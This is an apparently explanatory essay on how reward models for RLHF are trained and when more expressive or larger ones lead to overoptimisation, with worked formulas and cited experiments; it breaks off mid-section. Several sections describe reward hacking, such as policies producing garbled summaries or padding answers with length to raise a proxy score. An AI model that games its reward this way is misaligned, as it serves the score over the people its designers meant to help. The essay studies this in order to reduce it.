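# When a more expressive reward model makes alignment worse

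## How a reward model is trained and how its errors reach the policy

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train AI systems, chiefly language models, because no team of human graders could score every response that a training run produces. The reward model is trained on a limited set of human judgments and then scores responses in the graders' place. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside training on example answers and training on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

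A reward model that can represent more kinds of scoring rule can match human judgment more closely, but it can also learn the noise, habits and accidents in its training data. When does this make a policy trained on the more flexible reward model serve people worse than one trained on a deliberately limited one?

### From preference labels to a score

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, the model being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the policy is given "The color of the sky", picks "is", and then picks "blue". A program that plays Go gets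 its reward from the rules of the game, but most writing has no such rules, so the reward has to come from people. For example, *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that a user may want a funny answer, but nobody can write down a formula for humour.

The training data for a reward model usually consists of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They showed paid labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better, and they released 64,832 such comparisons. Even with close supervision, labellers and researchers picked the same summary only 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

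To turn choices into scores, most projects assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

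Suppose a reward model gives summary A a score of 1.4 and summary B a score of 0.4. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 would mean even odds, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Because the predictions depend only on the gaps, adding ten points to every score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

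Training starts from an existing language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Training minimizes a loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all labelled pairs. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose B, so a wrong prediction produces about four times the loss of a right one. Each label changes the score gap in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, so a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A, these changes cancel out at a gap of 1 (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73). With enough votes on a pair, the score gap therefore settles at the log-odds of the human vote.

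In practice, each pair gets only a few votes, so the reward model has to generalise across many pairs. Each label records which response won, but not why. The model can therefore lower its loss by using any property that helps predict the winner, whether or not people value that property. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses highly if they contained an apology.

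### Two ways to optimise against the scores

The simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

Researchers measure how far such a search moves the output from where it started with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Take a response from the new system, divide its probability under the new system by its probability under the old one, take the natural logarithm, and average over the new system's responses. Identical systems have a divergence of zero, and the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

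KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking everything the policy might write by score, from worst (0) to best (1). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws lands at position u with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n draws gives log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 256, it is only about 4.5 nats.

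Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, and many later papers repeated it as an exact equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. For n = 16 that factor is 480, but in ordinary prose any particular paragraph is usually so improbable that the overstatement is negligible.

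Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. Then the cycle repeats. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used 600 steps of 64 prompts with 8 responses each, which comes to 307,200 scored responses in a small academic run. Every step starts from the policy that the last step left behind, so the drift accumulates. To hold it back, developers subtract a penalty from the score:

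R = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy being trained, π₀ the policy before training, and β the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was before training loses 0.23 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

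KL divergence is a useful measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing either the proxy or the gold score.

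### Why search magnifies a scorer's errors

A reward model can be compared with a program that sorts photographs. If the program always mislabels one odd kind of picture that makes up one in a thousand, the mistake affects only those pictures, because the others do not change in response to it.

A reward model with the same flaw would give its highest score to one odd, worthless kind of response. The flaw would barely lower the model's accuracy on a test set of ordinary responses. But if the starting policy writes such a response once in a thousand times, one would appear among the candidates for 1.6% of prompts under best-of-16 and 63% under best-of-1,000, and would be selected every time it appeared.

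In reinforcement learning, as Beirami and colleagues note, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reward model scores all responses equally except for one odd response, which it overrates by half a point. The factor for that response is e^5, about 148, which raises its probability from 0.1% to roughly 13% after rescaling. Real training moves towards this optimum without reaching it.

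The search also leads the policy to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A few thousand comparisons cannot cover all possible text, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a model fitted to so little feedback will assign wrong values to unfamiliar inputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the same problem statistically. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour, because that is the behaviour its designers had in mind or collected labels on. Optimisation changes that behaviour, so the correlation may no longer hold.

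Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to varying degrees against an early reward model and had labellers compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One over-trained policy summarised a man's wish to learn gymnastics in a text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It used nearly the same words to describe a broken fridge and an unfair rent, and the reward model scored this style of writing highly.

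*Overoptimisation* occurs when the score being optimised (the *proxy reward*) still rises while the better measure of quality (the *gold reward*) falls. A policy engages in *reward hacking* when it earns proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy instead of doing what its designers intended. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if an increase in expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all policies that act with some randomness, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies. By that standard, practically every useful reward model is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore set a more practical threshold, under which hacking has occurred when optimising a correlated proxy leaves the true reward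 lower than it was under the starting policy.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring the gold reward throughout a training run takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced those judgments with a reward model, a synthetic set-up that much later research has copied. They treated the scores of this gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against each proxy, and scored the policies' output with both the proxy and the gold model. On average, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

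The pattern has held up since. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it even where written grading criteria supply the reward. Its severity varies a good deal. Wang and colleagues measured gold reward as the average of two 8-billion-parameter models and trained with a KL penalty. In their first run, the gold reward stopped rising at step 370 of 600 and stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. The gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, which is hardly overoptimisation in the strict sense, and they attribute the small drop to the penalty.

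Such an experiment precisely measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but it defines those labels as the truth. It therefore leaves out the errors that real labellers may make when they choose responses that only appear to be what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Treating the gold model's scores as the truth can also give odd results, as their own samples show. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy produced "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000 the selected answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it higher, at 0.55.

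Gold and proxy models may also make the same errors, since both are language models with similar training, and a shared error doesn't show up as a gap between their scores. Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against judges from two unrelated model families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. This is only partly reassuring, because the judges were also language models and may share some of the same errors.

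Human labels are also noisy, because people contradict themselves in a way that a gold model never does. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained policies on labels from crowdworkers, from 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the answers flipped at random, and from a single prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4. The single prompt matched the human majority about as often as another human did. Yet the policies trained on its labels showed no overoptimisation, while the crowdworkers' labels and the noisy simulated ones both produced it. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make for a worse reward model. Noise cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with labels that had none. But experiments with a gold model leave out a source of error that human data always contains, so they may well make heavy optimisation look safer than it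 would be with people. Two of these teams found the rise and fall with human labellers, so it is not an artefact of the method, but the point at which the fall begins is much less likely to carry over.

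## What "more expressive" and "worse" mean, and the argument in outline

The *expressiveness* of a reward model is the range of scoring functions it can represent. One class of reward models is more expressive than another if it contains every scoring function in the other class and at least one more. A reward model can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes that function, even if training never finds that setting.

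### One feature or two

Suppose every response has only two properties, quality q and length l, so we can write it as (q, l). Labellers compare three pairs of responses, and two scorers rate them as follows.

| Preferred | Rejected | Scores by q | Scores by q + 0.5l |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (2, 1) | 3 against 2 | 4 against 2.5 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 against 1 | 3.5 against 1.5 |
| (2, 5) | (3, 1) | 2 against 3 | 4.5 against 3.5 |

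Scoring by quality alone fits two of the three labels. Scoring by quality plus a multiple of length is more expressive because it includes quality-only scoring as the case where the multiple is zero. With a multiple of 0.5, it fits all three labels.

Now a policy produces a good short answer, (4, 2), and a poor long one, (1, 12). The quality-only scorer ranks the short answer higher, 4 to 1, while the richer scorer ranks the long one higher, 7 to 5. If people value only quality, the extra expressiveness did harm. If they value q + 0.5l, the richer scorer was right, and the simpler one left out part of what they wanted.

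We can't tell from the labels alone which of these is true. Even people who value only quality would pick (2, 5) over (3, 1) about 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, since the quality gap is 1. Collecting more labels would help us identify random mistakes like this but not a consistent bias, because a labeller who values length makes the same choices as one who values only quality but always overrates long answers.

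In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, they argue, because reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. Choosing between such explanations requires assumptions about people that observing their behaviour can't supply.

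*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) used assumptions of this kind. It modelled false beliefs and a tendency to overweight the near future, and inferred people's preferences and biases together. Even then, a few actions were often consistent with several sets of preferences. Restricting a scorer to quality is a similar but blunter assumption, because the designer decides before seeing any labels that length does not count.

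### Weighted sums, networks and judges

The least expressive reward models in common use are weighted sums of fixed features. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each response on 13 features, such as readability and factuality, and added length as a fourteenth. Training on preference labels then set only the 14 weights. Such a model can fit every possible pattern of labels on some sets of 14 comparisons, but on no set of 15. When trained on 20,000 comparisons, it therefore can't fit most of their peculiarities.

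The standard reward model, a fine-tuned network that outputs a single number, can represent far more. Training adjusts the network itself, and the score can depend on any property of the text that the network can compute, even one that nobody has named.

A language-model judge that reasons in text before giving its verdict can represent even more functions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey proofs that transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, are strictly more powerful if they can write intermediate text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain depends on how much they write. For example, a transformer that answers at once provably cannot check whether two points in a graph are connected. Few human preferences depend on anything like that, so the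 proofs show that the class of functions is larger, but not that the extra functions matter for grading prose.

These three classes nest only approximately. For example, a network that reads a response once may be unable to reproduce a sum of 13 separate ratings from a language model.

The literature also uses "expressive" in other senses. *RM-R1* (2025) uses "more expressive feedback" for the output of judges that write text, because a reader can follow their explanations. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses "more expressive" to mean larger, for reward models with 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

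### Size, training, data and the policy

Two reward models of the same size can differ in expressiveness. Go and colleagues built one of their weighted sums and the network they compared it with on the same language model of 3 billion parameters, but preference labels could change only 14 numbers in the weighted sum. Larger models also tend to have better pretraining, the general training on text that precedes any preference labels, and better pretraining can help without any change in expressiveness. When Go and colleagues replaced the model that rated their features with the stronger GPT-3.5, the same 14 weights selected better responses.

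*Capacity* here means the range of functions a reward model can reach in training, out of all those it could represent. It depends on the number of passes over the data, how many weights developers allow to change, and regularisation, which penalises extreme solutions. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) starts from the observation that reward models get worse on fresh data after a single pass, even though the functions the network can represent have not changed.

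The explanation uses three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the good option with one of the worthless ones 1,000 times, but with the other only once. There is a 27% chance that this single label favours the worthless option. If it does, a reward model that can set each option's score independently can always lower its loss by scoring that option even further above the good one. The gap therefore grows without limit, and the policy ends up choosing the worthless option. Stopping training early prevents this, because by then the 1,000 labels have raised the good option's score while the single label has barely changed the scores.

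Gao and colleagues found less harm from repetition. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas a single pass over four times as much data gave a much higher score. Their gold model's labels contained no noise, which may be why repeating them did no harm.

The amount of data therefore needs separate treatment. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much gold reward M comparisons can buy when the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. Up to a constant, the best achievable gain is

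√(min(log M, K))

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. In their experiments, the best gold score followed √(log M) closely from 600 to 300,000 comparisons for reward models of three sizes, even when the labels were noisy enough that about a third of them differed from the gold model's ranking. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula assumes that the labels reflect the gold reward apart from random noise. More data would not remove a consistent bias in the labels, such as favouring longer responses.

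How much the policy can change also matters, because a policy that can barely change cannot exploit the reward model much. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained policies on three reward signals. When training could change every weight, the policies scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 on a test of 1,000 prompts. When it could change only a small set of added weights, all three scored 0.295. An experiment with such a constrained policy could easily show no difference between reward models.

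Evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against judges that reason in text. The largest policy peaked much sooner, around step 130, compared with step 320 for a policy half its size. They also compared reasoning judges with judges of the same size that answer immediately. But they trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and the others on correct verdicts, so the judges differed in training as well as expressiveness.

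### What counts as worse

A reward model can be worse than another because the gold reward peaks lower or starts to fall sooner under optimisation. It can also overstate the policy's quality by more, because the gap between proxy and gold reward is wider. It can also fail on new kinds of input, such as very long answers when it was trained on short ones.

These measures can disagree. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

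R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. They chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it also fit a run with n up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β).

In an invented example, reward model A has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and reward model B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. Under best-of-16, A gives a gold score of 0.90 and B gives 0.81. Under best-of-3,300, A has passed its peak and fallen to 0.89, while B is at its peak of 1.07. A is therefore better for a developer who optimises lightly, and B for one who optimises hard. A study that tested only one value of n would miss this change in ranking.

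In real runs, the policy with the higher peak can also finish with the lower score. Raychev and colleagues rated policies by Elo, a scale computed from head-to-head comparisons. A policy trained against a reasoning judge that had learned from preference labels peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the same judge without the preference learning peaked lower but scored 542 at step 460. Users get the policy from the step at which training stops, so a high peak helps them only if developers measure the gold reward often enough to stop near it.

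The proxy–gold gap on its own is the weakest evidence of harm. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the gap can widen without any harm because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

### The argument, with the main objection to each step

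Go and colleagues proposed remedying reward hacking by limiting what a reward model can learn. The argument for such proposals has five steps.

1. Preference labels contain more than the intended target. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) gives wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery as examples of properties that go with preferred responses without being what designers want. The main objection is that people may genuinely value some of this surplus, as they do if they value q + 0.5l.
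2. A more expressive reward model fits more of the surplus. Limited data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes, and a more expressive class contains more alternatives. However, a flexible model that leans towards simple solutions need not use its freedom to fit noise.
3. Optimisation seeks out the resulting errors, in the way that the long, poor answer beat the short, good one. But a particular search may never reach the worst errors that exist.
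4. A restricted reward cannot represent those errors, just as no quality-only scorer can reward length. Yet errors can come back in through the features. A language model rates most of Go and colleagues' features, and length itself is one of the 14.
5. The restricted reward can therefore give the better policy. The restriction may still cost more than it saves, because it also shuts out things people value.

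Much of the dispute is about step 2. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) contrasts hard restrictions, which rule solutions out, with soft ones, which allow every solution but favour some. In the two-feature example, a soft restriction would keep length in the scorer but penalise giving it a large weight, so length would count only if the labels strongly supported it.

A model that fits every noisy label may still do well on new data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls such overfitting benign when predictions stay right almost everywhere, tempered when they are roughly right but noticeably degraded, and catastrophic when they are wrong everywhere. The possibility of benign overfitting weakens step 2, though perhaps less than it first seems, because a model that is right on typical inputs can still be wrong on rare ones, and an optimiser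 searches for those.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that the usual explanation of benign overfitting also assumes that simpler solutions are better. That is doubtful for reward models, because counting words is much simpler than judging quality, so a network that favours simple rules might learn to reward length instead of quality.

For step 3, Wahi shows that nesting by itself establishes little. If method B can produce every policy that method A can, then the largest proxy–gold gap B can reach is at least as large as A's. But a method that can move the policy further does not always reach a larger gap. In Wahi's counterexample, the starting policy picks each of three outputs equally often, and the proxy overrates one of them. A method that can move the policy 0.280 nats, but only away from the overrated output, never reaches a gap above 0.33, while one that can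 move it just 0.013 nats towards that output reaches 0.40.

Wahi's classes contain policies, but the same reasoning about nesting applies to scorers. If one class of scorers contains another, its worst scorer is at least as bad as the smaller class's worst, and its best is at least as good. Which scorer a developer gets depends on the labels and the training, so a proof about classes cannot replace experiments.

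Common experimental design supports the objection to step 5. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic real life, where human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. If a network with billions of weights leaves out part of what people want, a sum with 14 weights probably leaves out much more.

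## Do larger or more accurate reward models train better policies?

In experiments within a single family of models, larger reward models have usually trained better policies than smaller ones. We would expect the opposite if a reward model's extra freedom went mostly into fitting the wrong things, so these experiments are the most direct challenge to the idea that more expressive reward models are more dangerous to optimise. However, size is only a rough proxy for expressiveness, since larger networks also tend to have better pretraining.

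### What happened when the proxy grew

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons. Every model came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, including the gold model built for InstructGPT. They also trained two smaller proxies, but left them out because they barely beat chance.

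Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and the damage from heavy optimisation set in more slowly. In the best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew.

A smaller β raises the peak gold score and lets the policy move further before reaching it. The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at distance d = α/(2β) and height α²/(4β). Halving β doubles both. Since the KL divergence is d², the policy can then move four times as many nats before the gold score starts to fall.

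These invented numbers, with α = 1, show the effect.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at n = 150 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gold score at n = 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Highest possible gold score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Responses per prompt needed to reach it | about 150 | about 24 million |

A developer who draws 150 responses per prompt would get 50% more gold reward with the second reward model. They would probably never discover that this model can be overoptimised too, because nobody draws 24 million responses per prompt.

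For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here a single value of α worked for every proxy size, so β alone captured the effect of size. The slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. The height is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the height from 1.36 to 5.02. But the second peak is at about 400 nats, and there is little reason to trust a formula fitted to a few training runs that far out. The formula also fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

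### Two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an unrelated random error, and the gold score and the error both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for a high gold score and partly for errors that raise the proxy score, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to score 2 points above average on the gold score.

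With errors like this, the gold score still rises with the proxy score, but at half the rate. A reward model whose extra freedom added only errors of this kind would slow progress, but wouldn't make a policy worse than the one it started from.

The downturn needs another explanation, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length doesn't help. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to account for most of β. If so, their larger proxies were better mainly because they made smaller errors on unfamiliar text.

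That reading also suggests a remedy unrelated to size, which is to collect fresh labels on the policy's new output and retrain the reward model. If a developer does this k times at equal intervals and the coefficients stay the same each time, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. With β = 0.25, d = 4 and k = 4, the gain would be about 1.4. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

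### How size and data interact

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of each size on several amounts of data and found no sign that larger ones need more labels before they stop fitting chance patterns in the data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were close to useless. Averaged over sizes, the loss on unseen comparisons was 0.686 with 2,000 labels, hardly better than the 0.693 from guessing, and 0.655 with 8,000 labels. Above about 2,000 comparisons, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

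They also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how each reached that loss. Their data weakly supported this. If they are right, a larger proxy helps because it has a lower loss, and a small proxy trained on more data could do just as well.

The experiment favoured large proxies in two ways. The labels had no noise, so a flexible network had no mistakes to memorise. The gold model also had the same architecture as the proxies and at least twice as many parameters, so a larger proxy was closer to an exact copy of it. With human preferences, nobody knows whether making a language model larger brings it closer to the way people judge.

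### The ceiling that data sets

Aouad and colleagues derive a √(min(log M, K)) law for M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Their proof of the upper limit holds for any reward model, regardless of how it was fit, so the limit also applies to more expressive ones.

The proof assumes a simplified world in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response is a sensible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so on average it earns the mean. The question is how far above the mean a policy can get by using information about the rewards.

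One limit comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality relates the averages of a quantity under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. Applied here, it shows that for any positive number t the gain is at most

K/t + tσ²/2

As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so no policy within the budget can gain more than σ√(2K).

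The amount of data sets the other limit, and the smaller of the two applies. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the other suitable responses, so picking one of them earns the mean on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. The expected value of the best draw is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

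Suppose p is 1% and M is 300,000. About 6,000 labelled responses then suit the prompt, and the limit is 4.2 standard deviations. Reaching that limit takes 8.7 nats, and moving the policy further exposes it to the proxy's errors with no possible gain. Ten times as many labels would raise the limit only to 4.7 standard deviations.

If rewards are independent, as the proof assumes, a more expressive reward model can't raise the ceiling, because the labels contain limited information. But this result depends heavily on that assumption, under which a label on one response gives no information about a similar one. Real reward models are useful because they generalise between similar responses. A larger network with better pretraining may generalise further from the same labels, and the proof doesn't account for that advantage.

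In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled responses written by a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When Aouad and colleagues used noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better than √(log M) did. The experiments therefore show that returns to data diminish very quickly, but they support the exact formula less firmly.

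The evidence on size is more limited. Aouad and colleagues analyse how well the formula fits at each size but do not compare how high the different proxies peaked. They also tested noisy labels only on the two smaller proxies. The study shows that the law holds across sizes, but not whether a larger proxy gains more from the same labels or loses more when a third of them are wrong.

### Larger reward models on real preferences

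Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. No gold model had cleaned up these preferences. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the pairs and tested them on other people's preference datasets.

The benefit of size depended on the kind of test. On pairs where one answer was well written but wrong or off topic, models of every size improved steadily with more data. On questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, the smallest model improved on none of the six tests, the middle one got worse with more training on some of the harder ones, and only the largest improved on all six. More training helped none of the models on tests of subjective preference, where the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models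 did about equally well.

Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, the reward models relied on length even more than the voters did. They were right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs won by shorter answers and held steady on the others. Reliance on length declined as both the data and the model grew. Here, the models used extra capacity to learn exceptions to the crude rule that longer answers win, which is the opposite of what the argument against expressive reward models predicts. Once Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests.

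They also used the reward models to choose the best of 256 responses from one fixed policy. The larger reward model chose shorter answers, which scored clearly higher on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose language-model judge compares answers to difficult prompts and is instructed to value concision. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge tends to favour long answers, the two reward models were hard to tell apart until the scoring corrected for length. So whether the larger reward model was better depended on the judge's stylistic preferences.

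Best-of-n is only a light form of optimisation, whereas *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used full reinforcement learning. It trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe. The largest reward model produced the best Arena Hard scores, even after a correction for style. During training, the policy tended to raise its reward under the 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable under the 72-billion-parameter one. The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition, but on code the choice of reward model changed the score by less than 1%.

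This is some of the best evidence that larger reward models train better policies, because the policies were trained against the reward models and could have exploited them. In creative writing, Raychev and colleagues likewise found that larger language-model judges mostly trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

### Why size predicts little across families

Size stops being a good guide to a reward model's performance once the training data and method differ as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had filtered together. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score on seven benchmarks than the best earlier reward model with 70 billion. *RM-R1* notes two cases where reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters beat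 models from the same developer with 20 and 27 billion.

Pretraining can matter just as much. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained reward models, without human labels, to tell whether two responses came from the same language model. The reward models learned to score a response by how closely it resembled a reference response, then learned from human rankings which resemblances people care about. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by 5.8 percentage points at predicting preferences.

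That isn't a clean comparison, because Dou and colleagues' model scores with a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have. Within their method, though, performance improved predictably with computation. The results are consistent if size helps when everything else is equal but better data or a better training task can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in size.

These comparisons across families mostly measure accuracy, the share of labelled pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that scores on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy, were only loosely related to quality, and that vulnerability to reward hacking had a larger effect on how well the policy turned out. This is a reason to doubt that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy, as is often assumed.

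### Accuracy and the speed of training

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), using a quantity they call reward variance. For a given prompt, reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, with each response weighted by the probability that the policy writes it. It therefore depends mainly on how far apart the scores of likely responses are, whereas accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

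The following example has a policy with four possible responses. The true rewards are invented, and two scorers try to match them.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Accurate scorer | Rough scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 49.5% | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| b | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1 |
| c | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| d | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The accurate scorer ranks all six pairs correctly. The rough scorer ranks four correctly but wrongly places c above a and b above d. However, the accurate scorer's variance is only 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for the rough scorer.

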